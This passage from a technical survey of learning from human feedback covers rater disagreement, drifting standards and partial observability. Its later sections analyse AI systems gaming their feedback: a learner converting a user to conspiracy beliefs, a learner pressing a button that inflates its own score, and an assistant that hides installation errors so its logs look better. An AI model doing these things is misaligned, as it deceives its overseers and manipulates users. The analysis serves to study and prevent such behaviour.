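These rates don't show how much of the disagreement is error. If all raters share one standard and each picks the better output 84% of the time, two of them agree in 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of cases. Two raters also agree 73% of the time if nobody errs but 84% of raters prefer one output in every pair and 16% prefer the other.

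In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, 80% of the easiest, and 95% of those they had discussed with each other. Some of the disagreement probably arose because one researcher overlooked something that a colleague noticed, though discussing a comparison may also just lead people to adopt a shared standard.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets. In MultiPref, four raters compare each pair of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters score each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a pair as divided if raters preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. They found that 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs were divided. Weighted Cohen's κ was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2,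 on a scale where 0 means raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 means they always agree.

The researchers then read samples of the pairs on which raters disagreed and labeled each with one or more causes. Differences over length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and errors in the answers in only 14% and 24%. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from taste, or from requests with more than one reasonable reading. But these labels are also judgments, and the researchers agreed on them only moderately, with a κ of about 0.6.

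Published datasets can show much higher agreement because developers filter them. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), κ for helpfulness scores rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after reviewers checked the annotations. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a κ of 0.890 in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They collected at least three verdicts per pair on a scale from −3 to 3, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if these still differed by more than 2 points. This filtering removes careless verdicts, but also careful ones from people with unusual preferences.

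Individual raters are also inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares the scores the same person gave on similar prompts. The median rater's scores differed by at least 15 points in more than half of these cases in the PRISM dataset and in about a third in PluriHarms. Similar prompts can deserve different scores, but gaps this common suggest that some apparent differences in taste reflect unstable opinions.

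The outputs that raters see can hide disagreement too. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) and found that preferences varied widely within each country, for example between traditional and secular answers. When they sampled four answers from a language model in the usual way, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%.

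### Why more comparisons don't help

Suppose 60% of raters favour answer A by 2 units and 40% favour answer B by 3.5. On average B is better, by 0.4 × 3.5 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.2. If each rater follows her own Bradley–Terry model, those in the majority choose A with probability σ(2), or 88%, and those in the minority with probability σ(−3.5), or 3%. Overall, A wins

0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.03 = 54%

of the comparisons. A reward model fitted to the pooled choices puts A ahead by ln(0.54/0.46), or 0.16. With equal starting probabilities and a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the trained policy gives answer A 83% of the time. If the reward were the true average value, it would give A only 12% of the time.

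More comparisons only make the estimate of 0.16 more precise, and correcting for random flips raises the estimated preference for A further. A population where everyone favours A by 0.16 would produce the same data, and in that population A does have the higher average value. So no method can determine from pooled comparisons of this pair which answer has the higher average value. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, makes the same point about comparison data in general.

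This happens because the logistic curve flattens as preferences get stronger. When a rater's preference grows from 0 to 2 units, her choice probability rises by 38 percentage points, but growing from 2 to 3.5 units adds only 9 more. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an extreme case. If 70% of people favour an answer by 1 unit, it wins at least 0.7 × σ(1) ≈ 51% of its comparisons, however much the other 30% dislike it.

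### Borda count and hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns from pooled choices. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the instructions she followed. If all pairs are equally likely to come up and each output has its own reward, the fitted rewards rank outputs by Borda count, which is the probability that an output beats another one picked at random.

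At maximum likelihood, each output's predicted average win rate equals its observed one. The predicted rate rises with the output's reward, so an output with a higher observed rate must have a higher reward.

Borda count can give the wrong order even if, in every pair, most raters prefer the output with the higher average value. Suppose people value three answers as follows and always choose the one they value more:

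| | Detailed | Medium | Brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 60% of raters | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Value to 40% of raters | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average value | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Average win rate against the other two | 60% | 70% | 20% |

The detailed answer has the highest average value and beats each of the others 60% of the time. But the medium answer always beats the brief one, so it has a higher average win rate and gets the highest reward. Without the brief answer in the data, the detailed answer would have received the highest reward.

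Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% pretend to prefer the brief answer to the medium one, the medium answer's average win rate falls to 40%, and their favourite gets the highest reward.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled ranking matches average value if people's deviations from the average are independent and identically distributed across outputs, and a mild technical condition holds. This fails when one output matters a great deal to a few people. Their example is a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. Training on pooled feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which helps most users slightly but badly hurts the students who need the money.

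Ordinary reward models also give little sign that raters disagree. Zhang and colleagues trained one on combined HelpSteer2 scores. Its scores for two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on the better one and 1.22 points when they were divided.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each output a range of possible values. One version fits a mean μ and a standard deviation s to each output and predicts that a beats b with probability

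Φ((μ(a) − μ(b))/√(s(a)² + s(b)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They tested the method on HH-RLHF, where some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The share of the variation in value that the answers themselves explained was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data, and 0.53 for the two combined. The method therefore detected the mixture without any record of which instructions each rater had followed.

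Developers can train more cautiously by scoring each answer by the low end of its range, which gives strong objections from a minority more weight. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer to the safe one 25% of the time. A distributional model that scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its range did so 13% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness was only 2 percentage points lower.

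The method still doesn't solve the 60/40 example, because the formula gives A more than half of the wins only if A has the higher mean. The fitted ranges also depend on the model's assumptions. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that minimising an average loss over anonymous comparisons can't in general recover how much preferences vary, even from unlimited data.

### How much average value pooling can lose

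Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss with a concept from voting theory called distortion. It is the best achievable average value divided by the average value of the learned policy, for the worst possible population. They let each rater value outputs between 0 and 1 and prefer a to b with probability σ(c(u(a) − u(b))), where u is her value and c is how sharply her choices respond to it. If each rater makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

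(c/2) · (1 + e^(−c))/(1 − e^(−c))

even with unlimited raters. If a rater would choose her worst output over her best 1% of the time, c is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34.

The proof uses a small group of raters who care a lot about one output. With c = 4.6, suppose 19% of raters value a special output at 1 and every other output at 0, while the remaining 81% value the special output at 0 and every other output at 0.1. Every comparison is then a 50–50 split, so a learner can't tell from the data which output is special. The special output is worth 0.19 on average, and each of the others is worth 0.08. If there are many outputs, the learner will almost certainly choose one of the others.

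RLHF has a higher distortion. With no limit on how far the policy can move, RLHF's distortion is at least about c when c is large, and at most the square of the expression above, or 5.5 when c = 4.6. With a limit on the KL divergence from the starting policy, it can grow exponentially with c. In the proof, most comparisons involve an output that the starting policy almost never produces. The reward model fits those comparisons at the expense of the two outputs the policy can realistically produce. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the distortion can be this high when the compared outputs come from the starting policy.

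Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion, with or without a KL limit. It looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other allowed policy, instead of fitting a reward. In the three-answer example, that policy always gives the detailed answer. In the 60/40 example, it always gives A, so the minority always gets the answer it strongly dislikes. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey and Tamez, 2026) points out that the guarantee doesn't extend to subgroups, because the method optimises over the whole population.

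### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues show that pooled training can give too little weight to people with strong preferences. If the feature differences between compared outputs are normally distributed, each rater's weight is proportional to the average variance of her choices. In the 60/40 example, this variance is 0.105 for a rater in the majority and 0.028 for one in the minority.

The sign estimator replaces the logistic loss with a count of wrong predictions, so it picks the reward whose ranking agrees with the most recorded choices. In the three-answer example, it correctly ranks the detailed answer first.

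The guarantee assumes that people's values are spread symmetrically around the average. Two outputs with the same average value then each win half of the comparisons between them, and if one has a higher average value, it wins more than half. With linear rewards, the error in the direction of the estimated weights shrinks like n^(−1/3) with n comparisons, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about eight times as many comparisons.

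The estimator chooses A in the 60/40 example because the groups' preferences aren't symmetric, even though it doesn't count the minority's preferences as errors. If the groups were the same size, A would win only 46% of the comparisons and the estimator would correctly choose B.

Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, whom they created by giving GPT-4o-mini real people's survey answers. It reduced the angle between the estimated and true average weights from 63° under standard training to 41°. It also reduced the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order from about 12% to 8%, even though the simulated preferences weren't symmetric. The 2026 conference version of *The Sign Estimator* also reports more accurate predictions on real human feedback.

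### Treating disagreement as unreliability

Another approach estimates how reliable each rater is, an idea that goes back to Dawid and Skene (1979). Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collective Preference Optimization*, assume that there is one collective preference and that each rater reports it correctly with some fixed probability. Their algorithm alternates between estimating how likely each label is to be correct and updating both the policy and the raters' reliabilities.

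Suppose a rater's estimated reliability is 0.8 and the model gives her choice a probability of only 0.1. By Bayes' rule, the chance that her label is correct is

0.1 × 0.8/(0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 31%

so training gives 69% of the weight to the answer she rejected. This is useful if she clicked the wrong button. If she has different tastes, it trains the policy against them. Someone who usually disagrees with the majority can even get a reliability below one half, and then her choice of B counts as evidence for A. Cao and colleagues accept this, since they regard structured disagreement as equivalent to noise when the aim is a single preference.

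The estimated reliabilities provably converge to the true ones if the model already predicts the collective preference perfectly. But training is supposed to find the collective preference, so this proof doesn't show that the whole procedure finds it. In experiments, the method raised win rates on standard chatbot benchmarks by up to 7 percentage points.

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, also assume one correct standard. In each of T rounds, M sources compare the learner's attempt with one from a fixed policy. Each source's choice probabilities can differ from an ideal rater's by a total of at most ω over all rounds. Their algorithm's total regret is at most of order √(T/M) + ω, apart from logarithmic factors. In the worst case, no algorithm can improve on the larger of these two terms.

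With a million rounds and ω = 100, going from one source to a hundred reduces the first term from 1,000 to 100. Adding more sources then helps little, because ω stays at 100. Pooling all the labels as if they were unbiased can be far worse, with regret of order ω√T, which is 100,000 here.

This bound is useful when sources differ only slightly or for a short time. If the ideal rater in the 60/40 example goes by average value, she chooses A 45% of the time, while the majority chooses it 88% of the time and the minority 3%. Every source's probability of choosing A therefore differs from hers by more than 0.4. If such pairs come up in every round, ω grows in proportion to T, and the bound allows a constant loss per round.

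### Keeping the minority's preferences

If developers know which comparisons came from the same person, they can sort raters into groups and fit a separate reward model to each. This keeps the minority's preferences, but someone still has to decide how to combine the rewards or which users get which policy. In Aouad and colleagues' simulations, two groups did better than ordinary pooling, but three or five did worse than two, possibly because each group had less data. The sign estimator beat all of these without using raters' identities.

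Developers can also ask raters for scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting scores by least squares converges to each output's average value, even with hidden context. In the 60/40 example, this would correctly put B ahead by 0.2. This method works only if raters report their values honestly on a common scale, but a rater who knows the scores will be averaged has a reason to exaggerate.

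## Standards that change during training

A rater can disagree with her own earlier verdicts as well as with other people. If she starts rejecting compiler warnings that she used to tolerate, she will give opposite verdicts on the same log, and both may be sincere. Her standard may have drifted as she learned more about the software. The company may have hired new raters or rewritten its guidelines, so that the standard changes abruptly on a known date. The assistant's outputs may also have changed what she wants or how generously she scores.

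When a learner's outputs change the rater's standards, training can reward the learner for making the rater easier to please. This differs from a policy learning to exploit a fixed rater, which raises the error rate without changing the rater's standards. The learner only has to keep up with the standards if they change for outside reasons.

### Why learning never settles

Suppose a learner estimates how much a rater values an output. In each round, the rater gives a score equal to her current standard plus noise with variance 1, and the learner moves its estimate a fraction *a* of the way towards that score. If her standard is fixed, the learner can use *a* = 1/*t* in round *t*. Its estimate is then the average of all the scores so far, and the error shrinks to zero.

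Now let the standard rise by 0.001 every round. The average of all the scores reflects her standard halfway through the run, so after 10,000 rounds it is about 5 too low. Keeping a constant works better. Each round multiplies the old variance of the estimate by (1 − a)² and adds a², and these effects balance when the variance is a/(2 − a). The drift adds 0.001 to the gap between estimate and standard, and the update removes a fraction a of the gap, so the gap settles at 0.001/a. The mean squared error is therefore

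a/(2 − a) + (0.001/a)²

A large value of *a* makes the estimate follow the noise, and a small value makes it lag behind the changing standard. The best value is about 0.016, which leaves a root-mean-square error of about 0.11 however long training lasts.

The smallest achievable error is roughly proportional to the cube root of the drift speed, so drift that is eight times slower only halves the error. Adding raters also reduces the error, which falls to about 0.024 when each round uses the average of a hundred independent scores.

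If the drift is known to be steady, a learner can estimate its speed and correct for the lag, but that doesn't work if the drift is unpredictable. Suppose the standard moves each round by a random, normally distributed step with a standard deviation of 0.001. The best value of a is then about 0.001, and the error is about 0.03. If the noise in the scores is also normal, no other estimator can do better.

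### The shifting perceptron

The perceptron's mistake bound relies on a single direction u that stays right. *Tracking the Best Linear Predictor*, an earlier paper on changing targets, describes bounds that instead compare the learner with a sequence of rules and add a cost for each move from one rule to the next. Cavallanti, Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile (2007), in *Tracking the best hyperplane with a simple budget Perceptron*, prove a bound of this kind for a perceptron that gradually forgets. If it has already made k mistakes, its next mistake changes the weights to

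w ← (1 − λₖ)w + yx, where λₖ = λ/(λ + k)

The constant λ sets how fast it forgets, and λ = 0 gives the ordinary perceptron.

Suppose every example has length 1, and scale each ideal rule u so that it gives every signed example of its time a score of at least 1. A rule with margin γ then has length 1/γ. Let U be the greatest length of any of these rules, and let S be the total distance the ideal rule moves. With λ = S/(4U), the number of mistakes is at most

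e²(8SU + U²) + e(2S + 3U)

where e is about 2.718. If some examples fall short of a score of 1, the bound gains further terms that depend on the total shortfall.

With a margin of 0.1, U is 10. If the standard never moves, the shifting bound is about 820 mistakes, compared with 100 from the original theorem, so the bound is loose. Each complete reversal of the standard adds 20 to S and about 12,000 to the bound. A learner that knew when the reversals happened could restart at each one and make at most 100 mistakes between them. The shifting bound is more useful when the standard moves gradually or nobody knows when it moved. If the standard drifts steadily, S and the bound both keep growing.

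The proof shows why the learner should forget. Each mistake raises u·w by at least 1, minus what forgetting removes. When the ideal rule changes from u to u′, this progress can fall by as much as the length of u′ − u times the length of w. If w has length 100, a reversal can erase 2,000 units of progress, which may take 2,000 mistakes to regain. If w has length 10, a reversal can erase at most 200. In an ordinary perceptron, the length of w can grow like √k after k mistakes, so a change of standard can erase more progress the longer the learner has trained.

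Shrinking the old weights limits this damage but also discards progress that is still useful. With the recommended λ of 5 for ten reversals, a correction from halfway through the run counts about 1/32 as much as the latest one. The ordinary perceptron also has a bound for changing standards, but it grows with S² instead of S.

Cavallanti and colleagues found that a learner can also forget by deleting examples at random. Their other algorithm stores at most B examples. Once its memory is full, it discards a random stored example each time it makes a mistake, which on average removes 1/B of the old weights. The algorithm's bound is close to the shifting perceptron's as long as U is at most of order √B. On news stories with changing targets, it was more robust than algorithms that choose what to discard by a fixed rule.

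### Dynamic regret from comparisons

A learner can have no ordinary regret and still fail to adapt. Suppose output A beats B 80% of the time in the first half of training, and B beats A 80% of the time in the second half. A learner that always shows A has no regret compared with either fixed output, because each wins half the comparisons overall. *ANACONDA* (2022), a paper on learning from changing preferences, argues that a fixed benchmark soon becomes meaningless in such cases. Dynamic regret instead compares the learner with the best output in each round.

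Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, study a learner that shows two of K outputs each round and hears only which one the rater prefers. If the learner shows a and b, and i is the best output at that moment, its regret for the round is

½(P(i beats a) + P(i beats b) − 1)

The learner that always shows A therefore loses nothing in the first half and 0.3 per round in the second.

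No learner can keep dynamic regret low if preferences may change without limit, so the theorems assume a limited amount of change. One measure counts the stretches of rounds, S, during which the best output stays the same. The other, V, adds up the largest change in any pair's win rate from each round to the next. A limit on this total is called a variation budget. Apart from logarithmic factors, the best possible dynamic regret over T rounds is of order

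√(SKT) or V^(1/3) K^(1/3) T^(2/3)

Saha and Gupta prove both upper and lower bounds at these rates.

With ten outputs, a million rounds and ten stretches, the bound on total regret is about 10,000, or 0.01 per round, ignoring constants. But if the best output changes every 1,000 rounds, S grows in proportion to T and the bound stays at 0.1 per round. If win rates keep moving by 0.001 a round, the second expression gives about 0.22 per round, however long training runs. This bound grows with the cube root of the speed of drift, as the error does in the tracking example.

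The algorithm runs two learners against each other. Each picks one of the two outputs to be compared, gets a reward if its output wins, and raises the weight of outputs that win. After every round, each learner also adds a small share of the total weight to every output. Without this, an output that had lost for a long time could have so little weight that the learner would be very slow to return to it after the standard changed.

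The best rate requires the algorithm to know S in advance. Otherwise the guarantee weakens to S√(KT), which is about 32,000 instead of 10,000 in the example with ten stretches. *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret for Unconstrained Linear Bandits* (Rumi, Jacobsen and colleagues) describes a learner that adapts optimally to the number of switches, but it receives a numerical loss each round instead of a comparison. For linear problems with numerical rewards, *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision Making* (Wang, 2025) gives bounds that improve when the rewards are less noisy.

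These results assume a short list of possible outputs, which a language model doesn't have. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) does prove that average regret can approach zero for a neural network that learns from comparisons, but it assumes a fixed reward function and an extremely wide network.

### Direct preference optimisation with old data

Developers often train on comparisons that raters made over a long period. DPO gives all of them equal weight, so it treats a change of standard as noise. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, propose a version called non-stationary DPO. It uses a dynamic Bradley–Terry model, in which the rater prefers a to b at time t with probability σ(r(a, t) − r(b, t)). The aim is to learn the reward at the present time T. The method does this by maximising

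Σ δ^(T − t − 1) log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

where t is the time of each comparison and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. As in ordinary DPO, the policy's own probabilities stand in for r.

Suppose raters preferred a to b 80% of the time for 80 time steps, then changed their minds and preferred it only 20% of the time for the next 20. If each step has equally many comparisons, a wins 68% of the pooled data, and DPO learns to prefer it. With δ = 0.95, a wins only 41% of the weighted data, so the policy learns to prefer b, though it still underestimates how strongly raters now prefer b. With δ = 0.9, the figure falls to 27%, closer to the true 20%, but the estimate is noisier because fewer comparisons carry much weight.

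The regret theorem applies to policies that are a softmax of fixed features. It also requires good coverage and a reasonable number of comparisons from every time step. If the ideal weights move by a total distance of at most B, and the data contain n comparisons with d features, Son and colleagues give a regret of order

d√B / n^(1/4)

apart from logarithmic factors. For a fixed B, halving this takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times under the usual 1/√n rate for a fixed standard.

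The theorem limits the number of comparisons per time step, so getting more data means collecting it over a longer period. If the standard drifts at a steady speed, B grows in proportion to n, and the expression above increases. The theorem's full formula is tighter and levels off at a constant in this case, so collecting data for longer still doesn't remove the error.

Son and colleagues first tested non-stationary DPO on an artificial problem with 100 time steps. The ideal weights stayed fixed for a third of the run, turned gradually for a third, and then stayed fixed again. The method ordered over 80% of test pairs correctly for values of δ from 0.5 to 0.97. A method that dropped comparisons older than a certain age could do as well, but it depended more on choosing the right cut-off and often needed more training steps.

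They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 10,000 comparisons. One reward model supplied the preferences up to a certain date and another did so afterwards, much as a company might replace its raters. When most preferences changed and the change came late, ordinary DPO mostly learned the old standard, and its accuracy on the new one was up to about 20 percentage points lower than non-stationary DPO's. When nothing changed, the two methods did equally well.

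In another test, survey answers shifted gradually from American opinions to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Non-stationary DPO reached over 60% accuracy, while the ordinary methods reached about 55%. Adding the date to each prompt made little difference.

These experiments show that discounting works when the standard changes in the way the experimenters arranged, but none used a record of real people changing their minds. In one set of experiments, Son and colleagues also calculated δ from the date of the change, which they knew but developers would often have to guess.

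Discounting older verdicts also assumes that the latest standard is the right one. That makes sense if a company has corrected its guidelines. But if a rater has become tired and careless, her older verdicts are better evidence of what she wants, and discounting them makes training worse.

### When the learner changes the rater

The choice between an old standard and a new one is harder when the assistant has influenced the new one. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant had spent the weeks in between soothing her worries about her health, she might be fully satisfied with the order, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

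One way to model changing standards is to add the person's state of mind to the usual description of a task. An action can change that state of mind, and each state of mind has its own reward function. A problem is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal by every standard the person could come to hold.

Their main example is Bob, whose recommendation system can show him conspiracy theories. At first he dislikes them and would rate being shown one −100, but seeing one makes him a believer, and he rates each later one +100. Showing him nothing is worth 0. If he judges each step as he experiences it, a system that always shows him conspiracy theories gets a total reward of 100(T − 2) over T steps. This is positive when T is at least 3, so a system that maximises reward over three or more steps will turn him into a believer. By Bob's original standard, the same policy gets −100 at every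 step.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for people whose standard can change once, permanently. Suppose the highest average reward a policy can earn after the change, judged by the new standard, exceeds the highest it can earn without the change, judged by the old one. Then over a long enough horizon, every policy that maximises the rewards the person gives along the way will cause the change.

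Making the learner short-sighted removes some of these incentives but adds others. A system that looks only one step ahead has no reason to accept a worse result at first in order to convert Bob. But it may show a user clickbait to get the immediate click, while a system that looks further ahead would account for the fact that clickbait makes her distrust its recommendations.

Using only the person's initial standard doesn't solve the problem either. If Bob is already a believer when training starts, the system will keep him one, and convert him back if he changes his mind. The initial standard can also favour changing the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into that life and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes.

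They compare eight objectives:

| Standard used to judge the policy | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's standard at each moment | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to please |
| Her standard at the end | Ignores every earlier objection to the change |
| Her standard at the start | Can lock in early opinions or sacrifice her later self |
| The standards she would have had without the system | Rules out helping her improve on them, and can still reward influence |
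| Her standard at each moment, with no influence allowed | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Her current standard, looking one step ahead | Still permits quick forms of influence, and limits what the system can do |
| One standard that the designers choose | Requires them to decide which standard is correct |
| Every standard she could reach, with inaction as the minimum | Often permits only inaction |

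The last objective accepts a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reachable standard. Among the accepted policies, it picks one that no other beats under one standard without doing worse under another. A tutor could pass if the student would approve of the lessons both before and after taking them. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes, because every conspiracy theory is objectionable by his original standard.

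Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF resembles judging by the final standard, because raters compare complete answers after reading them. An answer can then win by changing the rater's judgment through persuasion or flattery. They treat sycophancy as consistent with this account. But sycophancy doesn't show that chatbots have changed what their users want, since a user may have liked flattery all along.

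The examples are small and artificial, so they prove that each objective can fail but not how often. They also assume that the learner already knows every standard and how its actions change people, so better measurement wouldn't remove the problem. Carroll and colleagues show that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable, as when a therapist changes how a patient judges her own life. Someone has to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable, just as Armstrong and Mindermann found that someone has to decide what counts as a rater's mistake.

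### Decoupled approval

Some forms of influence have a mathematical remedy. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) consider a learner that can interfere with its own feedback, for example by pressing a button that raises every score. Their solution is to ask the rater about a different action from the one the learner carries out.

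In each situation s, the learner draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one of them, a, and asks the rater about the other, k. If h(k) is her true approval of k and c is the amount that tampering adds to the score, the update is

θ ← θ + η(h(k) + c)∇ log π(k | s)

The executed action a can affect c, but k can't, so the average of c∇ log π(k | s) is the average of c times the average of ∇ log π(k | s). The second average is zero, as in the argument for baselines, so the learner gets the same update on average as it would without tampering.

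For example, suppose a coding assistant can either do its job or press a button that adds 10 to whatever score the learner receives. The rater scores doing the job 1 and pressing the button 0. In ordinary training, doing the job earns 1 and pressing the button earns 10, so the assistant learns to press the button. With decoupled approval, if the assistant presses the button with probability p, a question about the job gets an average score of 1 + 10p and a question about the button gets 10p. The average for the job is always higher by 1, but individual scores vary by 10 depending on the executed action, so learning may be slow.

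The rater could get a similar result by approving each action before the learner takes it, but the learner would have to wait for her every time. With decoupled approval she can answer later. She also doesn't need to recognise tampering, as long as she gives useful actions higher scores.

The theorem covers what Uesato and colleagues call additive, query-independent corruption. Tampering of this kind adds the same amount to the score of every action the learner might ask about, though the amount may depend on the situation that follows the executed action. It can describe a rater who becomes more generous towards everything when flattered, even if the effect lasts.

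The method can fail if a rater comes to prefer flattery, because her scores for flattering actions rise more than her other scores. It can also fail if tampering reverses the scores. In the example, a question about the job would then earn 1 − p on average and a question about the button would earn p, so training would favour the question about the button once p was above one half. If the corruption is arbitrary, Everitt and colleagues' lower bound on regret applies to every learner.

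Even when the corruption is additive, the guarantee covers only the average direction of each update, so the policy can still stop at a local optimum. The rater must also foresee the long-term consequences of each action, as with TAMER.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D environment where agents can tamper with their feedback. Standard agents learned to tamper, but decoupled agents avoided it and still did their tasks well. A program supplied the approval and met the theory's assumption about foresight, so the experiment didn't test how well people can judge actions in advance.

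Decoupling is harder to apply to a chatbot. A rater can judge a proposed shell command without anyone running it, but she can't judge an answer without reading it. If reading a flattering answer sways her, the effect comes from the output she is judging. The value of c then depends on k, and the step in the proof that separates their averages no longer holds.

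## Raters who see only part of the output

A rater with sound judgment and a fixed standard can still reward the wrong behaviour if she doesn't see everything the assistant did. The coding assistant's rater reads a log, and different events can produce the same log. She has to guess what happened, and training then rewards the assistant according to her guess.

### Apparent return

Lang and colleagues model a task as a sequence of states, such as "drivers installed" or "installation failed". The sequence is called a trajectory, τ. Each state has a reward, and the true return G(τ) is the sum of these rewards. The rater sees only an observation o, here the log, and forms a belief B(τ | o), which gives a probability to each trajectory that could have produced o.

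Suppose a log stops after the first of two installations. The rater thinks there is an 80% chance that the assistant stopped there, which is worth 1, and a 20% chance that it hid a failed second installation, which is worth −5. The log's expected return is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−5) = −0.2. When she compares two logs, she follows the Bradley–Terry model, but with these expected returns in place of the true ones:

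P(o beats o′) = σ(E[G | o] − E[G | o′])

Let G_obs(τ), the apparent return, be the return the rater expects trajectory τ to have, given the log it leaves. Standard training treats her choices as if she had seen the full trajectories. With unlimited comparisons, it therefore infers G_obs plus a constant, whereas it would have inferred G if she had seen everything. The best policy under the inferred return maximises V_obs(π), the average apparent return, instead of the true expected return V(π).

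This step requires deterministic observations, meaning that the same trajectory always leaves the same log. Suppose instead that one trajectory's log looks worth 4 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average apparent return of 2. It wins 74% of comparisons against a trajectory that always looks worth 0, so the learner would infer a difference of only 1.05 rather than 2.

### Hiding an error message

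In Lang and colleagues' first example, an assistant installs Nvidia's graphics drivers and may then install CUDA, a toolkit that needs them. The drivers are worth 1, a working CUDA adds 10, and a failed CUDA installation subtracts 5. The assistant can add a short instruction that discards error messages. The rater dislikes hidden failures, so each one subtracts a further c. A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers.

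Let p be the chance that CUDA installs successfully, and h the rater's probability that a log with nothing about CUDA hides a failure. With p = 0.5, h = 0.5 and c = 1, the returns are:

| After installing the drivers, the assistant | True return V | Apparent return V_obs |
|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |
| Stops | 1 | −2 |

Training picks the second policy, although the first is better.

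The threshold for this is easy to derive, because hiding errors matters only when the installation fails. A logged failure costs 5. After a hidden one, the rater sees a log that she thinks conceals a failure with probability h, so it appears to cost h(5 + c). Hiding therefore looks better when h(5 + c) < 5, or

h < 5/(5 + c)

With c = 1, the assistant learns to hide errors unless the rater is more than 83% sure that such a log conceals a failure. The threshold doesn't depend on p, as long as the installation sometimes fails.

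Lang and colleagues checked this with a simulated rater. They fitted a reward to each state from the rater's exact choice probabilities, computed the best policy for those rewards, and repeated this for different values of h and c. The best policy switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the formula predicts.

Even a careful rater can be below the threshold. If the untrained assistant rarely hides errors, perhaps only 5% of these logs conceal a failure, and a well-informed rater would set h at 0.05. She then counts a hidden failure as a loss of 0.3, though the actual loss is 6. Her belief is accurate for the logs she has seen, but training on her choices makes hidden failures common.

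### Why a worse policy can look better

The rater can be wrong about a trajectory in two directions. Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error E⁺ and the underestimation error E⁻ as

E⁺(τ) = max{0, G_obs(τ) − G(τ)}

E⁻(τ) = max{0, G(τ) − G_obs(τ)}

At most one of these is above zero for any trajectory, so E⁺(τ) − E⁻(τ) = G_obs(τ) − G(τ). Averaging over the trajectories that a policy π produces gives

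V_obs(π) − V(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

They then define two failures, each relative to a reference policy. A policy shows **deceptive inflation** if it has a higher E⁺ and a higher apparent return than the reference. It shows **overjustification** if it has a lower E⁻ and a lower true return. For example, a doctoral student overjustifies if she spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work. Her advisor is well informed, but they have no time left to discuss what to do next.

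The main theorem assumes deterministic observations. Let π maximise apparent return but not true return, and let π* maximise true return but not apparent return. Then π must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

To prove this, note that π looks better than π* and is worse:

[V_obs(π) − V_obs(π*)] + [V(π*) − V(π)] > 0

Regrouping the terms and using the identity above turns this into

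[E⁺(π) − E⁺(π*)] + [E⁻(π*) − E⁻(π)] > 0

At least one bracket must be positive. If the first is positive, π has a higher E⁺ and a higher apparent return, which is deceptive inflation. If the second is positive, π has a lower E⁻ and a lower true return, which is overjustification. In the CUDA example, hiding errors raises apparent return by 1 and lowers true return by 0.5, and E⁺ rises by the sum, 1.5.

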